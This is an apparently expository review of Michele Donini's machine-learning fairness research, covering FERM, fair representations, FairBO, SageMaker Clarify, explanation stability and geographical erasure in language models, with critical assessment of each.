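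FERM cut the gap by roughly half or more on every dataset and lost at most 3 points of accuracy. Tuning an ordinary SVM for fairness reduced it much less. The method by Zafar and colleagues had a smaller gap than FERM only on Drug, where it was 13 points less accurate. The results on the German dataset are noisy: the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points for both the fairness-tuned SVM and the Zafar method.

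The Adult result is less impressive because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would also be about 75% accurate, with no gap. Better evidence comes from the test using a nonlinear kernel with the sensitive attribute among the inputs, where FERM reached 81% accuracy with a gap of 1 point. An SVM tuned for accuracy reached 84% with a gap of 18 points.

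When the sensitive attribute was among the inputs, Donini and his coauthors could also test a method by Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a classifier after training. With nonlinear kernels, FERM had a smaller gap than this method on all five datasets and higher accuracy on all but Adult, where it was one point lower.

The change of features also worked with the Lasso, a method that sets most weights in a linear model to zero. On Arrhythmia, an ordinary Lasso tuned for accuracy reached 79% accuracy with a gap of 11 points, while the fair version reached 77% with a gap of 3. In a separate test on Drug, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 towards 0.3 reduced the error and widened the gap, as expected.

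### Group-specific models without the sensitive attribute

Access to the sensitive attribute usually made the ordinary classifiers more accurate but less fair. FERM could use the same information to reduce the gap, from 10 to 5 points for the linear model on Drug. But a linear model with the attribute as an input effectively has a different threshold for each group, which the law may forbid. In their multitask paper, Oneto and colleagues tried to keep the benefit without using anyone's actual group when making a decision.

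Their program learns one shared model and a separate model for each group, with a penalty that keeps the group models close to the shared one, so the model for a small group also benefits from the other groups' data. The program also imposes FERM's linear constraint. Since it does not have access to a new applicant's sex, it predicts sex from the other inputs and applies the model for the predicted group. Applicants with identical inputs therefore always get the same decision.

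The table shows the results for sex under equal opportunity, with accuracy averaged over the two groups:

| Dataset | Shared model, sex not used | Separate models, actual sex | Separate models, predicted sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.8%, gap 6 | 88.1%, gap 3 | 87.4%, gap 1 |
| COMPAS | 76.5%, gap 3 | 82.9%, gap 7 | 82.1%, gap 1 |

Using predicted sex kept nearly all the accuracy of using actual sex and gave the smallest gaps. The paper attributes this to the predictions being less reliable for people near the decision boundary. On Adult, the program predicted sex correctly for 87.3% of people overall but only 75.4% of those closest to the boundary. The choice of model is therefore partly random for borderline cases, which weakens the link between a person's sex and the decision.

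The results for race need more caution. Adult and COMPAS are very different datasets, yet the accuracies reported on them for race under equal opportunity agree to within 0.4 points in all 32 configurations. Oneto and colleagues do not explain this, and a replication would be useful.

It is also doubtful that predicting the attribute solves the legal problem. The paper called models that use actual sex "illegal" as shorthand and treated the predicted version as acceptable. But a lender that deliberately estimates each applicant's sex and then applies a different model to likely women is still relying on sex, through a proxy that is usually right. A court might treat this much like using applicants' actual sex.

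### Fair representations for new tasks

Both methods so far make one classifier fair for one task. But developers often train a representation once and reuse it for other tasks, and a model built on it can be unfair even if the original model was fair. In their work on transferable representations, Oneto and colleagues tried to make the representation itself fair.

They used a matrix $A$ to turn an input $x$ into new features $A^\top x$, shared by $T$ training tasks, and gave each task its own linear model on those features. Because they wanted demographic parity, they compared all members of the two groups, not only the positive examples. If $c_t$ is the difference between the groups' average inputs in task $t$, the constraint is

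$$A^\top c_t = 0, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Every linear model on these features then gives the two groups the same average score in the training tasks. The paper calls this "a crude approximation" of demographic parity, since it has the same weakness as FERM's linear constraint.

Their main theoretical result concerns tasks the program has never seen. If all tasks come independently from the same source, the expected squared difference between the groups' average features on a new task exceeds the average over the training tasks by at most

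$$\frac{96 \ln(8r^2/\delta)}{T} + 6\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\hat\Sigma\rVert_\infty \ln(8r^2/\delta)}{T}},$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $r$ is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of tasks, and $\hat\Sigma$ measures how the group differences vary across tasks. The bound shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so fairness does transfer in the limit.

The bound is only informative with many tasks, though. With 10 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, its first term alone is about 9.3 for 100 tasks and 0.93 for 1,000. Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared difference cannot exceed 4, so the bound guarantees nothing with 100 tasks. Support for using the method with only a few tasks must therefore come from experiments, and the paper reports that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on three real datasets.

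Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) later addressed the crude approximation in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, which used two measures of the distance between whole distributions, not just their averages. One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) objected that the paper made a claim about transfer but had no theoretical results on performance in new tasks. The meta-review also asked for such results and for more thorough experiments, but called the contributions significant.

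### Whether a smaller gap helps anyone

All these methods treat a smaller difference between groups as an improvement. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) argued that reducing this difference can leave every group worse off. They considered a positive prediction a benefit, such as a loan, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive that benefit.

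They then worked out how an SVM's predictions change as $\epsilon$ shrinks and the fairness constraint tightens. The SVM changes continuously, but the predictions for individual people flip only at particular values of $\epsilon$. Between those values, a stricter constraint raises the SVM's training loss and changes nobody's outcome. At some of those values, a person loses a positive prediction and nobody gains one. Always preferring the stricter constraint therefore violates the Pareto principle of choosing an option that everyone likes at least as much as the alternative. On the Adult dataset, the groups' welfare rose and fell as the constraint tightened, and some stricter settings were worse than looser ones by this standard.

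Hu and Chen used the constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which limits the covariance between group membership and the score across all people, whereas FERM compares only people with positive labels. Their argument still mostly applies to FERM, because it depends on $\epsilon$ entering linearly in the dual, an equivalent form of the optimization problem that SVM solvers often use. $\epsilon$ does enter linearly in the dual that Donini and colleagues derived for FERM, and Hu and Chen named FERM among the methods their result covers. The evidence from Adult doesn't carry over to FERM. How often FERM would make both groups worse off, and by how much, depends on the data.

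FERM's published results can't settle this, since they include the gap between the groups but not each group's rate. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people in group $a$ who would repay and 60% of those in group $b$, and a stricter constraint lowers both rates to 55%. The gap falls from 20 points to zero, but creditworthy people in both groups are approved less often. FERM's constraint allows this, and only the accuracy objective discourages it, because each wrongly refused applicant counts as an error.

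Two facts weaken part of the objection. When a stricter constraint changes no predictions, the lender makes the same mistakes on the training data, and only the hinge loss is worse. Hu and Chen's measure of welfare also counts a loan to someone who will default as a benefit. In one of the two cases they identified where a stricter constraint takes a positive prediction away from a group, the person had received it by mistake. But their basic point holds, and anyone using FERM should look at each group's approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

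### When the labels are biased

Equal opportunity also depends on the labels being right. In *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020) compared FERM with their own method on simulated data whose labels were systematically wrong. Each student had an original grade between 1 and 4 and deserved to pass if it was at least 2. The simulation lowered the grades of most students in one group by a point and raised those of most students in the other. The training labels were based on the altered grades.

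Their method subtracts the average features of a student's group and adds back the overall average. It ignores the labels and, unlike FERM, can handle continuous sensitive attributes, such as age, but it requires the attribute when making a prediction. Over ten runs with 1,000 training examples each, its predictions were almost independent of group and matched the deserved results better than those of a linear SVM or linear FERM.

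This was a favourable test for their method. The simulated bias was nearly a constant shift for each group, which subtracting group averages removes. Grünewälder and Khaleghi also judged fairness by how strongly predictions depended on group, which is closer to demographic parity than to the equal opportunity that FERM is designed to achieve. When they showed that their features automatically satisfy FERM's constraint, they left out the condition that the label be positive, so the result applies to a demographic-parity version of FERM. The experiment is still a good illustration of what can go wrong when a lender or a school trains FERM on unfair past decisions.

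## Fairness, explanation and tuning tools at Amazon

FERM changes how a classifier trains, so it only helps people who can alter the training algorithm and accept a kernel or linear model. AWS's customers often bring other kinds of models, perhaps with processing steps before and after them, and AWS can do little more than run the whole pipeline and look at the results. Much of Donini's work at Amazon was about what a tool can achieve under those conditions.

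The tuning service in SageMaker, AWS's platform for building and running machine-learning models, treats a customer's model this way. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020), by Perrone, Shen and colleagues, explains that the customer specifies the hyperparameters, their ranges and a score to optimise. The service then runs a new training job for each trial, choosing the settings by random search or Bayesian optimisation. Donini was one of the paper's 15 authors.

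### Tuning under a fairness limit

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, added a fairness limit to this kind of search and called the result FairBO. The other authors were Robin Schmucker, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Cédric Archambeau and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, whose own method had been compared with FERM in the 2018 experiments. They started from the observation that models of similar accuracy can differ a lot in fairness. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees) with random settings to predict reoffending, and found that accepting 67% accuracy instead of 69% could cut the gap between groups from 0.13 to 0.04.

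To choose each trial, FairBO fits two Gaussian processes to the results so far. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty for settings nobody has tried. One predicts the validation error $f(\lambda)$ for hyperparameters $\lambda$, and the other predicts the fairness gap $c(\lambda)$. If $\lambda^*$ is the best setting so far that meets the limit $\epsilon$, the expected improvement is

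$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(\lambda^*) - f(\lambda))],$$

and the program tries the setting with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) \cdot P(c(\lambda) \le \epsilon).$$

Until it has found a setting that meets the limit, it maximises the probability alone.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the best acceptable model so far is 82% accurate. The program predicts that candidate A would be 86% accurate with a gap of 0.12, and candidate B 84% accurate with a gap of 0.04. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the accuracy predictions are certain and each gap has a standard deviation of 0.04. A then has about a 4% chance of meeting the limit and B about 60%. Each candidate's score is its predicted accuracy gain in percentage points times this chance, which is $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$ for A and $2 \times 0.60 = 1.2$ for B. The program therefore trains B next, whereas ordinary Bayesian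 optimization would choose A. If training confirms the predictions for B, it becomes the best acceptable model. The program can't return A if its gap exceeds the limit, however accurate it is.

FairBO works with any type of model because it needs only two numbers from each trial, the error and the gap. It can also enforce several limits at once by multiplying the probabilities of meeting each, assuming these are independent. The survey *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) objected that the method was designed for a single definition of fairness. This seems wrong, since Perrone and colleagues had tested it with three definitions together on the Adult income data, with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

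In the main experiments, they tuned random forests on Adult, German and COMPAS, with a limit of 0.05 on the demographic-parity gap. On Adult, FairBO found a good model within the limit five times faster than random search. In an example run, ordinary Bayesian optimization got stuck among accurate but unfair models and found no model within the limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

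A further test compared FairBO on linear models with other fairness methods, under a looser limit of 0.10. Each method got 100 tuning trials:

| Method | Error on Adult | Error on German | Error on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| FairBO | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| Rebalanced data without the sensitive attribute | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Zafar's earlier method | 18.7% | 27.2% | 41.1% |
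| FERM's change of features, as preprocessing | 22.8% | 23.1% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |

FERM did best, as expected of a method that acts directly on the model's parameters, but its lead over FairBO exceeds the margins of error only on COMPAS. So one can get most of the benefit without changing the training algorithm. The main weakness is that the errors were measured on the same validation data that guided the search. After 100 trials, some of the winning model's low error and small gap may be due to luck, and a separate test set would have shown how much.

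Donini and his co-authors also looked at which hyperparameters mattered for fairness. These were mostly ones, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest, that control regularization, meaning how strongly training favours simple models. They conjectured that a simpler model is less able to pick up differences between groups. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its inputs gives everyone the same prediction and satisfies every definition of fairness they used.

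They released their code through AutoGluon, an open-source library.

### Bias measurements in SageMaker Clarify

FairBO requires someone to have already chosen a fairness measure and a limit. Clarify, which Amazon launched in December 2020, is for an earlier stage, when a customer wants to know whether there is a gap. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Donini is one of the paper's 21 authors. (Michaela Hardt, the first author, isn't the Hardt whose method Donini compared with FERM.)

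Some of Clarify's measures need only the training data and others need the model's predictions. The authors illustrated them on 1,000 German credit applications, comparing foreign workers with everyone else:

| Measure | Stage | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Before training | Sizes of the groups | −0.94 |
| Difference in labels | Before training | Shares with good credit | −0.055 |
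| Difference in predictions | After training | Approval rates (demographic parity) | 0.27 |
| Disparate impact | After training | Ratio of the approval rates | 0.73 |
| Recall difference | After training | Approval rates among good risks (equal opportunity) | 0.13 |

The labels hardly differ between the groups, but the model approves foreign workers much less often. The size of that gap is less certain than it looks, because the comparison group is only about 3% of the data, or at most 30 or so people. A difference of 0.27 and a ratio of 0.73 between the approval rates imply that the model approved practically everyone in that group, and a single refusal would have lowered its rate by at least 3 points. Hardt and colleagues noted the imbalance but gave no margin of error for the gap.

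Clarify also has a measure for cases where a third factor might explain a gap between groups. In the classic example, Berkeley admitted a higher share of men than women overall because more women applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, women generally did better. In this case, the measure would compare men and women within each department and then average the results.

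For models already in use, Clarify does take sample size into account. The customer sets an acceptable range for a bias measure, and Clarify raises an alert only if the 95% confidence interval for the live data lies entirely outside that range. These checks run through Model Monitor, which also checks for changes in a model's inputs and accuracy. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022), which Donini also co-authored, describes the service.

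Nigenda and colleagues tested the alarms on the Adult dataset, where the shares of high earners in the two groups differ by about 20 percentage points. The alarms were almost always right with about 2,000 examples. With 200, they were right more than 80% of the time when the acceptable range allowed no gap or gaps of up to about 22 points, and slightly less often when it allowed gaps of up to about 11 points. The team chose 200 as the standard sample size, which seems low for a high-stakes model.

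In the version of this test where no alarm was the correct result, the gap was still 20 points, which was within the acceptable range. So if the monitor raises no alarm, the gap is within the limits its owner chose, but those limits could be bad.

### Explanations and their stability

Clarify's other main function is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. It uses SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory and treats the inputs as players who share a payout. The contribution of input $i$ out of $M$ is

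$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other inputs and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. Say a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.5 with no information, 0.7 with income alone, 0.6 with savings alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.25. Savings add 0.1 or 0.2, for a contribution of 0.15. The two contributions sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With 50 inputs there are about $10^{15}$ sets, so Clarify uses an approximation called KernelSHAP.

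Hardt and colleagues gave two examples of customers using these explanations. Zopa, a British lender, gave its underwriters the inputs that contributed most to a high fraud score. The German football league used Clarify on a model that estimates the probability of scoring. For a goal by Jadon Sancho in January 2020, the model had estimated a probability of 0.18, about twice the average, and Clarify attributed this largely to how little defensive pressure he faced.

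An explanation of a model's prediction can sound convincing and still depend on random choices made in training. Zafar, Donini, Dylan Slack, Archambeau, Sanjiv Das and Kenthapadi tested for this in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), using KernelSHAP and three gradient-based methods. They trained two classifiers for each of the 16 combinations of four datasets (financial headlines, two sets of film reviews and short biographies) and four pretrained language encoders. The two differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder. They agreed on the vast majority of predictions, which is a reason to expect similar explanations.

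The team took the 25% of words that each explanation ranked highest and measured the overlap, defined as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They also compared the first model with an untrained one, which had the same encoder but random values in the layers above:

| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
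| Vanilla saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

In a text of 100 words, an overlap of 65% means that the two lists of 25 share about 20 words, far more than the 6 or so expected by chance. Still, a person could get a somewhat different explanation for the same decision because of a random number. The two simplest gradient methods did worse. Their explanations of a trained model were about as similar to those of an untrained model as to those of the trained model's twin, so they apparently depended little on what the top layers had learned. KernelSHAP, the method in Clarify, clearly did better on this comparison.

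Another test measured how many words had to be deleted, starting with the highest-ranked, before the prediction changed. For a trained BERT model on the longer film reviews, deleting 10% of the words was enough when KernelSHAP ranked them, compared with 58% in random order. But every method also beat random order on the untrained models. Zafar and colleagues concluded that researchers should check this kind of score against an untrained model before relying on it.

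I don't think this shows that the explanations were false. Two models can agree on nearly every label but rely on different words, especially in a review that praises a film five times. Correct explanations of the two models would then differ. The paper suggests redundancy in text as a possible cause. An untrained model also responds to some words more than others, so a good explanation method should rank words better than chance there too. But for someone who wants to know why a lender turned them down, it matters little whether the instability comes from the explanation or the model. The study covered only text, so it's weaker evidence about the tables of financial data that Clarify's customers often use.

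### Use and closure of the service

In Clarify's first few months, 64% of jobs computed feature attributions, 36% computed bias measures, and 42% of all jobs monitored deployed models. The 64% figure overstates deliberate interest in explanations, since 54% of the explanation jobs came from AutoPilot, an Amazon tool that builds models automatically. Hardt and colleagues found that customers often got the configuration file wrong, so the team added menus and stopped relying on people to read the documentation. Customers also asked which bias measure to use. Hardt and colleagues answered that the choice depends on the application and that removing every kind of bias at once is impossible.

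None of this shows that anyone received fairer treatment. Better evidence would be a case where a customer found a gap, changed the model and checked the new decisions and, ideally, what happened to the people affected. Both customer examples in the paper are about explanations. Clarify may well have led to such changes, but the published usage figures can't establish that.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though it will maintain the tool's security and availability, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can still use it to measure bias and explain predictions from tables, text and images, as AWS's *Model Explainability* describes. AWS also closed Model Monitor to new customers, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. These closures are only weak evidence that Amazon has lost interest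 in fairness specifically, because AWS changed the status of a wide range of services around then, as Tarre reported in *AWS adds Claude Sonnet 5 as it trims older services* (2026).

AWS now advises customers to compute the bias measures, which it calls "standardized arithmetic", in their own code and to run the open-source SHAP library directly. That description is accurate for the formulas, most of which need only counts for each group. But the 2021 paper justified Clarify partly by saying that customers found it tedious to piece such tools together themselves. AWS offers reference designs that should save them some of that work.

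### Language models

The fairness measures so far compare decisions about people, but a program that writes text often makes no such decisions. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski, Donini, Archambeau and Danish Pruthi (2023) studied a different kind of harm, in which a language model underestimates the probability that someone lives in a given country. GPT-2, for example, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

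They took the probabilities that a model gives to 127 countries after a prompt such as "I live in" and compared them with each country's share of the English speakers in all 127. A country counts as erased if its true share $p_i^{\text{true}}$ is more than three times the model's probability $p_i$. The overall score adds up

$$p_i^{\text{true}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{true}}}{p_i}$$

over the erased countries. A country with 6% of the speakers and a model probability of 1% adds $0.06 \ln 6 \approx 0.11$. If the model gave it 3%, it would add nothing, because the ratio would be only 2.

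Across 955 versions of the prompt and ten models, 105 of the countries were never erased in the combined results. All ten models erased Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Madagascar. Larger models did about as well as smaller ones. The erasure probably comes from the training data. GPT-NeoX, the largest model, had an erasure score of 0.46 against the population figures but only 0.08 against how often each country appeared in its training text. That text also scored 0.46 against the population figures. The paper describes this link as a correlation.

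To reduce erasure, they trained the smallest GPT-2 further, using the erasure score as the loss. Erasure fell to a low level, including on prompts with pronouns that weren't in this extra training, but it fell less on prompts with new verbs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 5%. This shows that further training can correct a model's answers to one question with a fairly small loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. They didn't test whether the model would also write more, or better, about Nigeria in a story or a news summary, and these results are little evidence that it would.

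The measure is also open to doubt because it relies on counts of English speakers that are partly self-reported and are missing for much of central Africa. It assumes that models should reflect populations instead of writers, so a model that accurately predicts who writes "I live in" on the English-language internet could still score badly. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) makes the related criticism that the study mentions colonialism as the context in which scholars study erasure but doesn't explain how that context bears on its own measure.

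A year later, Donini and nine colleagues presented fmeval, an open-source library for testing language models, in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist et al., 2024). They wanted non-experts to be able to use it, so they limited it to five kinds of test: accuracy, factual knowledge, robustness to small changes such as typos, toxicity and stereotyping. The stereotyping test uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical one. A score of 0.5 counts as unbiased. A model with strong prejudices in opposite directions could also score 0.5, so one should look at the separate scores for race, religion and other categories. Donini and his colleagues warned that the sentences reflect American stereotypes and that some pairs are of poor quality.

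As an example, they used fmeval to choose among seven anonymised question-answering models. One of the two finalists was more accurate and robust, and the other had a lower toxicity score (0.07 against 0.47). The library's scores could not determine which of these advantages mattered more.

The ten models in the erasure study had at most 20 billion parameters and are several generations old, so its results are of little use for judging current ones. Repeating the study on a commercial model may be difficult, since many closed systems don't reveal the probabilities it relies on. Schwöbel and colleagues planned to add a test for geographical bias to fmeval, but AWS's 2026 list of the library's tests doesn't include one. Clarify is no longer open to new customers, but AWS still recommends fmeval for models hosted on SageMaker, with Amazon Bedrock Evaluations as a managed alternative. AWS also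 offers filters that check a model's output while the model is in use, which the 2024 paper named as a possible extension.

### Donini's published views

In their Amazon article for a general audience, Donini and Oneto wrote that even what it means for a model to be fair is an open research question, and called their own work a small step forward. They considered building fairness into training the most natural approach, but acknowledged that it had so far required solutions tailored to particular tasks. They also wanted people to keep checking throughout a model's life that it behaves as intended.

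They described explainability, interpretability and privacy as "deeply connected" to fairness and thought that progress in these areas could be mutually reinforcing. Hardt and colleagues, again including Donini, put more weight on conflict and named the trade-offs among accuracy, interpretability, bias, privacy and robustness as a key challenge. These views are compatible, but I find the second more useful to someone building a system. For instance, checking for bias usually requires data on race or sex, which a privacy rule might bar a company from collecting.

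In a footnote to *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone and colleagues wrote that predicting reoffending is highly contested and that they used COMPAS only because it was a popular benchmark. They did not want to suggest that a statistical criterion could make such predictions fair without careful human involvement.

The Amazon article also summarises *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* as one of three papers "we've published". Its method adjusts numerical predictions after training so that they have the same distribution in every group, while changing them as little as possible. The article gives no author list for the paper, and Donini's bibliography doesn't include it, so this evidence isn't enough to count it as his work.
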